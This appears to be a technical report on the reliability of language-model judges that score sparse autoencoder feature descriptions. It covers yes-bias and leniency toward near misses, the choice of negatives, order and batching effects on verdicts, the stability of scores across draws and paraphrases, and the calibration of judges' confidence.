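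*Judging the Judges* offers a simple way to describe the yes-prone judge. *Judging the Judges* (2024) is about models that mark exam answers as correct or incorrect, but the same reasoning works for descriptions. Suppose the judge properly applies the description with probability c. The rest of the time it ignores the description and says yes with probability y. Then

sensitivity = c + (1 − c)y

specificity = c + (1 − c)(1 − y)

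Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 equals c, so c is Youden's index. The tendency to say yes, y, equals (1 − specificity) / (1 − c). For the yes-prone judge in the table, c is 0.65 and y is about 0.86, whichever negatives one uses.

For the lenient judge, c and y depend on which negatives are used. With unrelated reviews, c is 0.93 and y is about 0.29, so the judge seems to lean towards no when it isn't applying the description. With the other seat complaints, c is 0.55 and y is about 0.89, so it seems to lean heavily towards yes. The formula assumes that the judge's guesses don't depend on the text, which isn't true of a lenient judge. Finding out which problem a judge has therefore requires both easy and hard negatives.

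### Do language models lean towards yes?

Asking about a statement and its opposite can reveal a general tendency to agree. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) did this with a 50-item questionnaire in which some items measure a trait, such as extraversion, and others measure its opposite. It scored each answer from 1 to 5 by how much of the trait the answer indicated, then subtracted the average for the reversed items from the average for the others. People score close to 0, and a program that always strongly agreed would score 4. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was not statistically distinguishable from no bias. These models are old, and the task is very different from judging whether a description fits, because there is no text to check a personality item against.

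A closer test points the other way. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a clause is valid or whether a sentence is a definition. The neutral version of a question offered two named options ("Valid" or "Void"), and another version asked for a yes or no ("Is this clause valid?"). If models leaned towards yes, they should have chosen "yes" more often than they had chosen the matching option. On the 3,394 English questions, all five did the opposite:

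| Model | Chose the first option in the neutral version | Said yes in the yes-or-no version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% |

This made both correct and mistaken rejections more common. There was no clear pattern in German and Polish.

Braun's published counts don't really support the paper's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. The paper bases this on how often they said "no" when asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" GPT-4o picked the first option 2,129 times in the neutral version, so to be consistent it should have said "no, I don't disagree" just as often. It did so only 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than consistency required. The models seem to have become more likely to reject the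 statement, whether that took a "yes" or a "no". A judge is normally asked whether the description fits, so under either explanation it would reject too often.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards answering yes and others strongly towards no, and that this is still true of current reasoning models. The models judged whether one statement follows from another, which is fairly close to judging whether a description follows from a text. So there is no good reason to assume that an untested judge leans towards yes, and it may well lean towards no.

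### How judges handle near misses

None of those experiments focuses on examples that nearly fit. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides figures on these near misses. In that study, 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether each piece of feedback, including its own, was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, so the researchers could measure the judges' sensitivity and specificity.

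Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. It is easy to overlook because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.6, yet it would be right about 91% of the time. A judge that accepted everything would be right more than 92% of the time.

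Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge. It rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). It was also better at telling valid feedback from invalid, with a Youden's index of 0.37, compared with 0.21 for the judge in the calculation.

The judges' mistakes were also far from independent. A majority vote of all 14 rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. If each judge had independently caught a quarter of it, the vote would have rejected only about 4%. So most judges probably caught the same small group of obviously bad items and missed the rest.

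This study's results could reflect either leniency or a general tendency to say yes. Nearly all the negatives were hard. In about four-fifths of them, a capable model had made a wrong suggestion about a real part of the student's program, and in the rest it had referred to code that wasn't there. The researchers didn't include feedback written for a completely different program, which a lenient judge would reject but a judge prone to saying yes might accept.

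The task is also harder than the one in this report. Each item gets a yes-or-no verdict, as in D5, but the judge has to work out what a faulty program does, what the student intended and whether the proposed fix would work. A judge checking whether a review "mentions lack of legroom" only has to read the review. A judge may accept bad feedback because it can't find anything wrong with it, which is much less likely with a short review. Jain and colleagues leave testing whether their result holds in other fields to future work, and I would not expect a specificity of 25% on airline reviews.

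The closest match to the task is a fuzzing test in a July 2024 EleutherAI blog post, which used Llama 3 70B as the judge. For each feature, the judge was given 50 passages with the right tokens marked and 20 with randomly chosen wrong tokens marked. All 70 passages activated the feature, so a wrongly marked passage could still be on the right topic. The judge did well on the correctly marked passages, but EleutherAI reports that it "utterly fails" on the others. The post gives no failure rate and suggests that the task may have been too hard for the model.

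Later fuzzing results are quite different from EleutherAI's. In the stored runs that Chen examined, three judges accepted only 69 to 79% of the positives. Their balanced accuracies imply that they rejected roughly nine in ten negatives, so they missed positives more often than they accepted negatives. A randomly marked token is often a comma or a word like "the", which few descriptions fit, so a competent judge should find most of these negatives easy to reject. EleutherAI's result may reflect Llama 3 70B or the prompt more than judges in general.

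Recent models also accept some near misses, such as "relax and enjoy the sun" in the grammar study by McCurdy and colleagues, but a few published examples don't show how often this happens.

### Why the choice of negatives matters

The same judge can look too strict on one test and too lenient on another, depending on the negatives, which are the examples that don't fit the description. If every negative is unrelated to the description, even a very lenient judge will reject nearly all of them, so almost the only errors the test can reveal are rejections of examples that do fit. If every negative is closely related to the description, most of the errors may be false acceptances.

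Many tests of feature descriptions still use easy negatives. For example, van der Ben and colleagues drew ten random sentences per feature on which it was inactive. Such negatives are easy to collect and can expose a description that is completely wrong, but they do little to expose one that is too broad.

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "the word 'stop'" fits every passage that activates the feature, but it also fits passages about bus stops or people who stop for lunch. Few random passages contain the word, so the description can still get a nearly perfect score. EleutherAI says simulation has a similar weakness, because a model that predicts activity on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation.

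The table gives the balanced accuracy for an idealised version of this test, in which the random negatives never contain "stop" and the close negatives always contain it in some other context.

| Description | Judge | Random negatives | Close negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | Applies the description exactly | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | Accepts any "stop" | 1.0 | 0.5 |
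| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | Applies the description exactly | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Random negatives can't distinguish any of these cases. Close negatives reveal a problem in the first two, but both get the same scores even though the problem is a bad description in the first and a bad judge in the second.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for bad descriptions by testing them on close negatives, which are sentences chosen because they resemble the text that activates a feature but do not activate it themselves. They report that these sentences are more effective at proving descriptions wrong and expose biases in existing interpretability methods. They also argue that automatically written descriptions tend to be too broad and to overlook features that respond to several different things. To address this, they write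 each description as a set of components and refine it repeatedly using a tree search.

It makes sense that descriptions come out too broad, because a model shown only passages in which "stop" activates the feature can't infer that other uses of "stop" don't. If the broad description then scores well against random negatives, nothing in the process leads the model to narrow it.

Close negatives are rare in ordinary text, but they are a fair test because they are common among the passages that a broad description picks out. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and the word appears ten times in other contexts for every time it follows one of those. Then ten out of every eleven passages that fit the description "the word 'stop'" will not activate the feature. Anyone who uses that description to find or predict the feature's activity will encounter such passages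 constantly.

Close negatives can also come from passages that activate a similar feature. EleutherAI tried this, identifying similar features by comparing the directions in which the SAE's decoder writes them back into the model's activity. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes comparing features by how often they are active on the same text. The judge rates one passage that activates only the feature being tested and one that activates only the similar feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the first passage a higher probability of fitting the description.

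McCann wants this test because many features share a description. In a public set of 722 features described by people, 101 had the description "plural nouns", although notes on some of them added details such as "algebra contexts". If two neighbouring features are both described as "plural nouns", a judge cannot use the description to tell their passages apart, however well it predicts each feature's activity against random text. McCann did not run the test with a judge, and many of the 101 features come from different layers or different models, so a judge would not need to tell them all apart in practice.

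Comparing pairs also cancels out a general tendency to say yes, because raising both probabilities equally doesn't change their order. It doesn't cancel out leniency, which raises the probability for the near miss in particular. McCann's formula gives no credit for ties, so a judge that answers only yes or no and accepts both passages would score 0, while guessing would score 0.5.

### Telling a broad description from a lenient judge

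Researchers can test a description without relying on a judge by having a language model write new texts that fit it, then measuring whether the feature activates on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions, described as web development instructions. Texts written from that description did not activate the feature at all. Texts written from a narrower description, which mentioned the Dart programming language and specific objects in its code, activated it strongly. Another feature's original description was third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The description covered that word but was much too broad.

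Puri and colleagues found a similar problem with a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described only as "belt". Texts written to be about belts didn't reliably activate it. The description still did well when GPT-4o mini rated natural passages, because the passages that activated the feature did contain the word "belt", so the problem would not have been visible from those ratings alone.

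With this method, a model that writes poorly may produce texts that don't fit the description, and one that writes well may happen to cover only the cases that activate the feature. For example, if a feature activates only on "don't stop" and the description is "the word 'stop'", the model might write ten sentences that all contain "don't stop". The method also doesn't measure whether the judge is lenient.

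Minimal pairs can test the description and the judge together. A minimal pair consists of two texts that are as similar as possible, except that one has the property in question and the other doesn't. For the airline description, a pair might be:

- "The seat was narrow and there was no room for my legs."
- "The seat was narrow and there was no room for my bag."

A judge that accepts the first and rejects the second is responding to the right detail. One that accepts both may be lenient, or it may tend to say yes to anything. Testing it on an unrelated sentence, such as the one about the museum, will help show which. A pair should count as correct only if both verdicts are right, so that a judge that always says yes gets no pairs right and one that guesses at random gets a quarter. The two texts should go into separate prompts, because a judge given both at once could pick the better one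 without deciding whether either fits.

With features, each text needs three pieces of information: whether people say the description fits, whether the judge says it fits, and whether the feature is active. Take "Don't stop here" and "Do stop here", and suppose the feature is active only on the first. For the second text, the possible results include:

| Description | People say it fits | Judge says it fits | Feature active | Likely problem |
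|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | Yes | Yes | No | Description too broad |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | No | Yes | No | Judge too lenient |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | No | No | No | None |

An ordinary detection test can't distinguish the first two rows, because it records only the judge's verdict and the feature's activity, which are the same in both. Only the human label differs between them. Comparing that label with the judge's verdict tests the judge, and comparing it with the feature's activity tests the description. A few dozen pairs won't show how often a judge errs on natural text, because somebody chose them to be difficult, but they can show whether the judge or the description needs fixing.

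EleutherAI notes that language models are not very good at writing text that almost contains a concept, so people should check any pairs that a model produces. It also suggests replacing the words that activate a feature with synonyms that don't, or keeping those words and changing the ones around them. Either method could produce many pairs with little effort, although a replacement may change whether the description fits.

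A test can also keep the text the same and change the description, for instance from "mentions lack of legroom" to "mentions lack of headroom". *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested near-miss descriptions on 80 artificial features whose correct descriptions were known in advance. Each feature was strongly active on one type of scene, moderately active on another and inactive on a third. The wrong description swapped the strong and moderate types. Scoring methods based on yes-or-no verdicts or on fuzzing ranked the correct description higher for at most 22 of the 80 features, while a method called DAME did so for all 80. Even a perfect judge would give the same yes-or-no verdicts for both descriptions, because both say that the feature is active on the same two types of scene. The low counts therefore don't show that the judges are lenient.

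Minimal pairs can also show whether warning the judge helps. D5 warned its human raters about the halo effect, and some prompts now give judges similar advice. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters feature descriptions with a prompt that tells the judge not to reward descriptions of a whole sentence's topic, and to be wary of vague ones such as "things" or "important words". One can test such a warning by running the same pairs with and without it. If the warning works, the judge will reject more of the near misses while still accepting the texts that fit. If the judge also rejects more of the texts that fit, the warning has only made it more likely to reject any text.

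## How much do wording, order and choice of examples change the result?

A judge's verdict can change when a researcher lists the possible answers in a different order, rewords the question or puts several examples into one prompt, even though it should depend only on the description and the example. Researchers usually measure this with a flip rate, the share of examples whose verdict changes when only such a detail changes. When two verdicts on a clear yes-or-no question differ, one of them must be wrong, so the average error rate across the two prompts is at least half the flip rate. A low flip rate is only weak evidence that the verdicts are right, because a judge can make the same mistake with every version of the prompt. For example, it might always accept any complaint about an aeroplane seat as "mentions lack of legroom".

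### Which of two texts comes first

The 2022 judge that Zhong and colleagues built compared each pair of texts twice, in opposite orders. Write V(s, x₁, x₀) for its answer when it sees x₁ first and has to say whether x₁ has more of the property s than x₀ does, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The score for the pair is

score = (V(s, x₁, x₀) − V(s, x₀, x₁) + 1) / 2

There are four possible outcomes:

| Answer with x₁ first | Answer with x₀ first | Score |
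|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | (1 − 0 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| No | Yes | (0 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0 |
| Yes | Yes | (1 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| No | No | (0 − 0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |

Suppose x₁ always comes from the collection that the description should fit better, and the judge always favours the first text. If researchers asked only once, with x₁ first, every pair would get a yes and every description would get a perfect 1. Asking a second time with the order swapped would bring every description's score to 0.5, the same as guessing.

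The score treats two yeses and two noes alike, but only two yeses must include an error. Two noes can both be correct, for instance when the property is "is longer" and both texts have the same length. It therefore helps to keep the raw answers and count the double yeses.

The swap stops the judge's habit from favouring either collection, but can't recover comparisons the judge never properly made. Suppose the judge compares properly on a share c of the pairs and says yes both times on the rest, and x₁ truly has more of the property in a share p of pairs. The average score is then cp + (1 − c)/2. A clear description with p = 0.8 and c = 0.9 scores 0.77. A vaguer one with p = 0.9 and c = 0.5 scores 0.70, so it ranks lower even though it separates the collections better. Zhong and colleagues also trained their judge on both orders of each pair, which should have weakened the habit. The swap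 doubles the number of questions to 800 for each description.

Some later models' answers still depend on order. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini compare two business models, then swapped the order in which the two appeared. All three language models' answers shifted to some degree, with GPT-4o mini's shifting the least.

### The order of answers and worked examples

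Judging one text at a time avoids this bias because there is no second text to favour. But the prompt still lists the permitted answers in some order and often includes worked examples.

The order of the answer options matters little on easy questions. In *Maya a1* (2026), Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, sorted 246 short texts into three or five categories, with the categories listed in every rotation. Judging by the published percentages, the order changed the model's answer on only three texts. The model was right on about 97 to 99% of the texts, so few can have been hard for it to classify.

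*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to go along with users, also found mostly small order effects. The main exception was GPT-5 mini, which favoured the option listed last by up to 23 percentage points when it had to answer yes or no, but the option listed first by up to 16 points when it restated its answer in its own words. A correction designed for one answer format could therefore increase the bias in another. It is safer to present each order equally often. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge when an AI agent should ask permission, found that doing so brought every model's answers closer to the votes of the benchmark's three annotators.

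The broadest recent measurements come from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* They had ten models sort 200 sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, after reading 25 worked examples. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Lowest flip rate | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the numbering of the classes | 8.5% (GPT-5.4) | 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick) |
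| Reorder the worked examples | 10% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 33% (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Move the worked examples after the sentence, or half before and half after | 13.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 61.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

A yes-or-no judge would probably change its answer less often than the models in the table. With five classes, many sentences fall near the line between "negative" and "very negative", and in further tests by Wang and colleagues, models were more accurate and more stable with fewer classes. The last two rows also count a sentence if any of several arrangements changed its class, so their rates are higher than a single comparison would give. The first row reflects a change in the meaning of the labels as well as their order, because 5 stands for "very positive" in one version and "very negative" in the other. For a judge that writes 1 for "fits" and 0 for "does not fit", the equivalent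 would be to make 0 mean "fits".

Some answers would have changed even without reversing the numbering. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with some randomness in the models' choice of words, as in ordinary use. Depending on the model, giving the same prompt twice changed 0% to 16% of answers, while reversing the numbering changed 9.5% to 21%. For four of the ten models, the difference between these rates was small enough to be due to chance.

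A pipeline that always uses the same worked examples in the same order will never show these flips. Its scores still depend on that order, so another team using the same examples in a different order may get different scores.

### Several examples in one prompt

Paulo and colleagues put five passages in each detection prompt, so the verdict on one passage may depend on the others. Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested for this effect with larger batches in *Judged in Company*. They had five open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters judge 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, then divided the same items into new random batches.

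This changed 11 to 22% of the smaller models' yes-or-no decisions about whether a comment was harmful or a student's short answer was good enough. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, it changed 6 to 15%. On an easier task, judging star ratings from reviews, it changed only 2.9 to 3.9% of the smaller models' decisions.

In one case, Qwen3-4B marked a student's answer as correct when it was the only one in the prompt. In three random batches, it marked the same answer as partly correct twice and correct once. The model gave each verdict a probability of at least 0.85, so its confidence did not show that the verdict could change with the batch.

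The effect arises because a language model writes its verdicts in order. By the twelfth, it has read all 25 texts and written 11 verdicts, any of which can influence the next. Xie and Alanwar tested the influence of earlier verdicts and neighbouring texts separately. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9 to 26%. Decisions about the first item in a batch were the most stable: 4% changed when the items after it were rearranged, compared with about 10 to 12% for items in later positions.

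A minority of borderline items could produce flips on this scale. If the model answers yes for an item in a share p of all possible batches, two random batches disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 2% when p is 0.99 and 50% when p is 0.5. If verdicts on 30% of the items were evenly split and the rest never changed, the flip rate would be 15%. For a description such as "mentions lack of legroom", most flips would then come from borderline reviews like the one by the passenger who sat sideways to Vancouver.

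Overall accuracy can stay about the same despite all of this, because some verdicts change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In Xie and Alanwar's tests, batching changed the AUROC (the chance that a judge scores a random positive above a random negative) by only −0.033 to +0.010. They also cite a study of social-science labelling in which batches of 25 to 100 items lowered accuracy by less than two points for most current models. Batching may do little harm if someone only wants to know how common a complaint is, but someone who wants a list of the reviews that contain it will get a different list each time.

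Batching also shifts verdicts in a consistent direction for some items. The majority verdict from 15 random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8 to 18% of cases. More than half of the flips between batches remained after a vote over nine arrangements of the same batch, partly because each item kept the same neighbours. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and storing the model's processing of the shared instructions, which avoids most of the extra cost. Their batches were five times as large as those in the detection prompt, so the effect may be smaller with that prompt.

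Testing several descriptions on one text in a single prompt can also save money. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tried this with lists of true-or-false criteria, and accuracy fell in seven of eight settings. With lists, the small model Qwen2.5-3B output "true" more often at every position, especially near the beginning and middle. The outputs of the larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

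### Different words for the same description

Changing a description's wording is a fair test only if the meaning stays the same. "Complains about cramped seating" and "mentions lack of legroom" are similar, but only the first fits the review about a narrow seat that would not recline, so a judge is right to accept that review under the first wording and reject it under the second.

"Mentions" and "is about" differ in a similar way. A long complaint about the food with one line about legroom mentions legroom but isn't about it. No one seems to have published flip rates for this pair of wordings, and even a good judge would change some answers, because the wordings differ in meaning. Many feature descriptions contain neither phrase. Van der Ben and colleagues prompted their description writers for phrases such as "Mathematical equations and formulas". The judge then had to decide which passages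 "possess the feature", without being told whether a single equation in a page of prose was enough.

That judge's instructions had another fault, which also appears in the detection prompt by Paulo and colleagues. In both, the judge must answer 1 "if the sentence is correctly labeled" and 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled". This makes sense for fuzzing, where some tokens are marked, but the passages in detection have no labels. A capable model can probably guess the intended meaning, but the instructions should state it.

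Negating a description should reverse every clear verdict. A review that fits "mentions lack of legroom" does not fit "does not mention lack of legroom", so if a judge answers yes to both, its answers contradict each other. The swap formula also applies here, with the negated description in place of the swapped texts, and it gives 0.5 to a judge that always answers yes.

Braun's legal questions suggest how often negation causes trouble, although they test the wording of a question rather than a description. Judging by the totals, GPT-4o's answers to the neutral version and to the version that asked whether it disagreed conflicted on at least 19% of the questions, assuming every answer was usable. Just replacing the two named options with "yes" and "no" changed at least 26% of its answers. Both figures are minimums because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

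Smaller changes in format usually have less effect. Xie and Alanwar also reworded their instructions and renamed the keys that identify each item in a batch. They report only how many more decisions changed with new batches than with these edits. By subtraction, the edits probably changed about 5 to 9% of decisions for the smaller models and 2 to 6% for the larger ones.

### Flips that come from the scoring

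A change in wording can sometimes change the recorded verdict without changing the total probability the judge gives to yes or no. Suppose the probabilities for the judge's next word are 0.30 for "Yes", 0.25 for "yes", 0.35 for "No" and 0.10 for everything else. A program that compares only "Yes" with "No" records a no, while one that adds the two spellings of yes records a yes, by 0.55 to 0.35. A small change to the prompt could move enough probability from "yes" to "Yes" to reverse the first program's verdict.

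*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the effects of an answer's position, its label, the word itself and the verdict it stands for, which a simple comparison of yes and no answers would mix together. It points out that a model can favour the word "yes" or "no" without tending to agree or disagree with the content. It also describes two existing remedies. One combines different forms of the same answer, as in the example above. The other measures how much a model favours each answer when the prompt has no real content, and then corrects for that preference. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the literature suggests that such corrections often remove a preference for one answer.

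Programs can also misread written answers. If a model returns four verdicts for five passages, or gives an explanation first, the program may record the verdicts it can't find as rejections. Wang and colleagues avoid this by counting unreadable outputs separately.

Another of their results may partly reflect the design of the test. With the small model Qwen3-8B, replacing the numbers 1 to 5 with words such as "very negative" raised the flip rate for reversed labels by 59.5 points and accuracy by 1.3 points. If the researchers reversed the words as they had reversed the numbers, the model was supposed to label an enthusiastic sentence "very negative". A model that kept using the words in their ordinary sense would then count as having flipped its answer.

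Misreading is unlikely to explain the batch effects, because Xie and Alanwar used the same answer format in every batch, and changing the names in that format altered far fewer decisions than changing the batch did.

### How stable are the scores of feature descriptions?

A feature's score combines many verdicts, so some flips will cancel out. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much variation remains. They took SAEs from two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each test. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout. They then varied four things separately:

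- The body of text: the Pile and C4 (two general collections), Wikipedia, or computer code from GitHub.
- The random draw: five different sets of ten passages from the 100 on which the feature was most active.
- The explainer, meaning the model that wrote the descriptions: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini.
- The phrasing: the original description and three paraphrases.

Only the last test kept the passages and the intended meaning of the description the same, because each new draw or body of text came with new passages and a new description.

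They computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores. For purity, the judge rates whether each passage contains the described concept, and the score measures how well the strength of the feature's activity separates passages that clearly contain the concept from passages without it.

Their main measure of stability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

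ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes from one run to the next. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time. Two invented cases show what it measures:

| | Stable test, run 1 | Stable test, run 2 | Unstable test, run 1 | Unstable test, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
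| Feature A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Feature B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Feature C | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The averages are identical, but the ICC is 0.95 for the stable test and −0.36 for the unstable one. A true share can't be negative, but researchers have to estimate the variance between features by subtracting noise. The estimate falls below zero when the features' average scores are closer together than expected from noise alone.

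These are the published values, with Pythia first and Apertus second. By convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
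| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

A single feature's detection score typically varied by between 0.04 and 0.05 for both models, whether the description was paraphrased or new examples were drawn. This estimate combines the ICCs with the standard deviation of detection scores across features. The ICC was much lower in the draw test because features differed less from one another there. The standard deviation was about 0.05 for both models, compared with about 0.11 for Pythia and 0.16 for Apertus in the paraphrase test.

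That is roughly one verdict, since detection normally used ten passages on which the feature was active and ten on which it was not, and each changed verdict moved the score by 0.05. Drawing new passages changed individual scores only slightly more than paraphrasing did. The ICC was much lower in the draw test mainly because the features in it had similar scores, and 20 passages are too few to tell such features apart.

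Using more passages, as Paulo and colleagues did with 200 per feature, would help. If the choice of passages caused all the variation between draws, ten times as many would raise detection's ICC from 0.18 to about 0.68 for Pythia and from 0.07 to about 0.43 for Apertus, according to the standard Spearman–Brown formula. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the description also changed with each draw.

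Fuzzing's low ICC under paraphrase is harder to interpret. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude from it that fuzzing responds to surface wording rather than meaning. But average fuzzing scores were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A judge that is mostly guessing would give unstable scores even with the wording unchanged, and none of the tests repeated an identical prompt to check for this. Paulo and colleagues got a median fuzzing score of 0.76 with different SAEs, a different judge and worked examples in the prompt. The low ICC may therefore reflect this version of the test more than fuzzing in general, though layout cues can also raise fuzzing scores.

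There is something odd about the simulation scores. The average over all features changed greatly from draw to draw, and in the same way for both models:

| | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

With 159 or more features in each average, chance should move these numbers by only about 0.02, so something about each draw must have affected most features at once. The program may have used the same random seed for every feature, which would have put the strongest and weakest passages in the same order for every feature in a draw. The simulation prompt asked for one number per passage. If the judge tended to give higher numbers to earlier passages, its predictions would correlate positively with the true activity in some draws and negatively in others. This is only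 a guess, but if it is right, part of what looks like sampling noise is an effect of passage order.

### What accounts for the variation

Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores, and compared this with the effect of changing the type of SAE. The percentages exclude differences between individual features and come from the paper's full table, which differs in places from its main text.

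| Model and score | Body of text | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Type of SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Pythia, detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Pythia, purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Apertus, simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Apertus, detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
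| Apertus, fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Apertus, purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The paper's main comparison sets the sum of the first four columns against the fifth, the type of SAE, so the type of SAE was unlikely to come out larger. But even on its own, the body of text affects scores more than the type of SAE in every row. A researcher who tests one SAE on Wikipedia and another on the Pile therefore can't attribute the difference in scores to the SAEs. The exception to the general pattern is detection on Apertus, where the type of SAE mattered about as much as the draw.

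Some of the effect of changing the body of text may be real. One Pythia feature got a description about bacteria and infection on the Pile and one about computer viruses on GitHub. Both may be correct, since the feature could respond to both biological and computer viruses. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which contain similar text. Their point is fair, but switching between the two also changes the passages and the description, so some of the instability they attribute to the body of text is probably the same noise that appears between draws.

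The instability matters most when people use these scores to pick out the best-described features, as they often do. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten features with the highest detection scores under different paraphrases and found that about nine were the same. Under different draws of examples, fewer than one was the same on average, which for Apertus is what random selection would give. Ties probably contribute to this. When scores move in steps of 0.05 and most features are within a step or two of each other, many features share the same score, so the choice of a top ten is partly arbitrary.

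A weakness of the paraphrase results is that Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, and a model's own rewordings may be easy for it to follow. In a smaller check on Pythia, GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases. Detection's ICC was 0.87 and fuzzing's was 0.33, so the contrast between them doesn't depend on which model did the rewording.

A larger limitation is that the study used only one judge, Gemini Flash. Another model might be more sensitive to wording or have less trouble with fuzzing, so the study can't show how much of the variation is specific to Gemini Flash. It also used only one layer of each language model. And it measured whether scores were consistent, not whether they were correct. A judge that accepts every passage containing "stop" for the description "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" could give that description a similar but wrong score in every draw and under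 every paraphrase.

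## Do a judge's confidence scores match how often it is right?

If a judge gave low confidence scores to the verdicts that were likely to be wrong, people could check those and accept the rest. Researchers get confidence scores from language models in three main ways.

One way to get a confidence score is to read the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" just before it writes its verdict. If "yes" gets 0.6, "no" gets 0.2 and other words share the rest, the rescaled probability of yes is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Researchers can also ask the model to state a number, such as 80%. Or they can ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and use the share of yes answers as the score, so seven yeses in ten runs give 0.7.

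All of these can be turned into confidence in the verdict. A judge that gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 answers "no" with a confidence of 0.8. But the methods can give very different results for the same model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be accurate when its stated confidence isn't, or the reverse.

Token probabilities are often unavailable. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, used 19 language models through commercial services, and none returned usable token probabilities. Token probabilities are also less informative for models that reason at length before answering. Such a model has usually settled on a verdict before writing it, so the final probability tends to be close to 1. For this reason, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks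 Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) took its readings from some reasoning models at an earlier point.

An answer's token probabilities also depend on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models to factual questions fixed and read the token probabilities after different prompts. A correct answer had a higher probability than a wrong one 57% of the time after a bare question, and 76% of the time after the prompt that had produced the answer. The figure for stated confidence was 70%, so which method looked better depended on where the token probabilities were read. For a judge, it makes sense to read them at the point where it gives its verdict.

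### Measuring calibration

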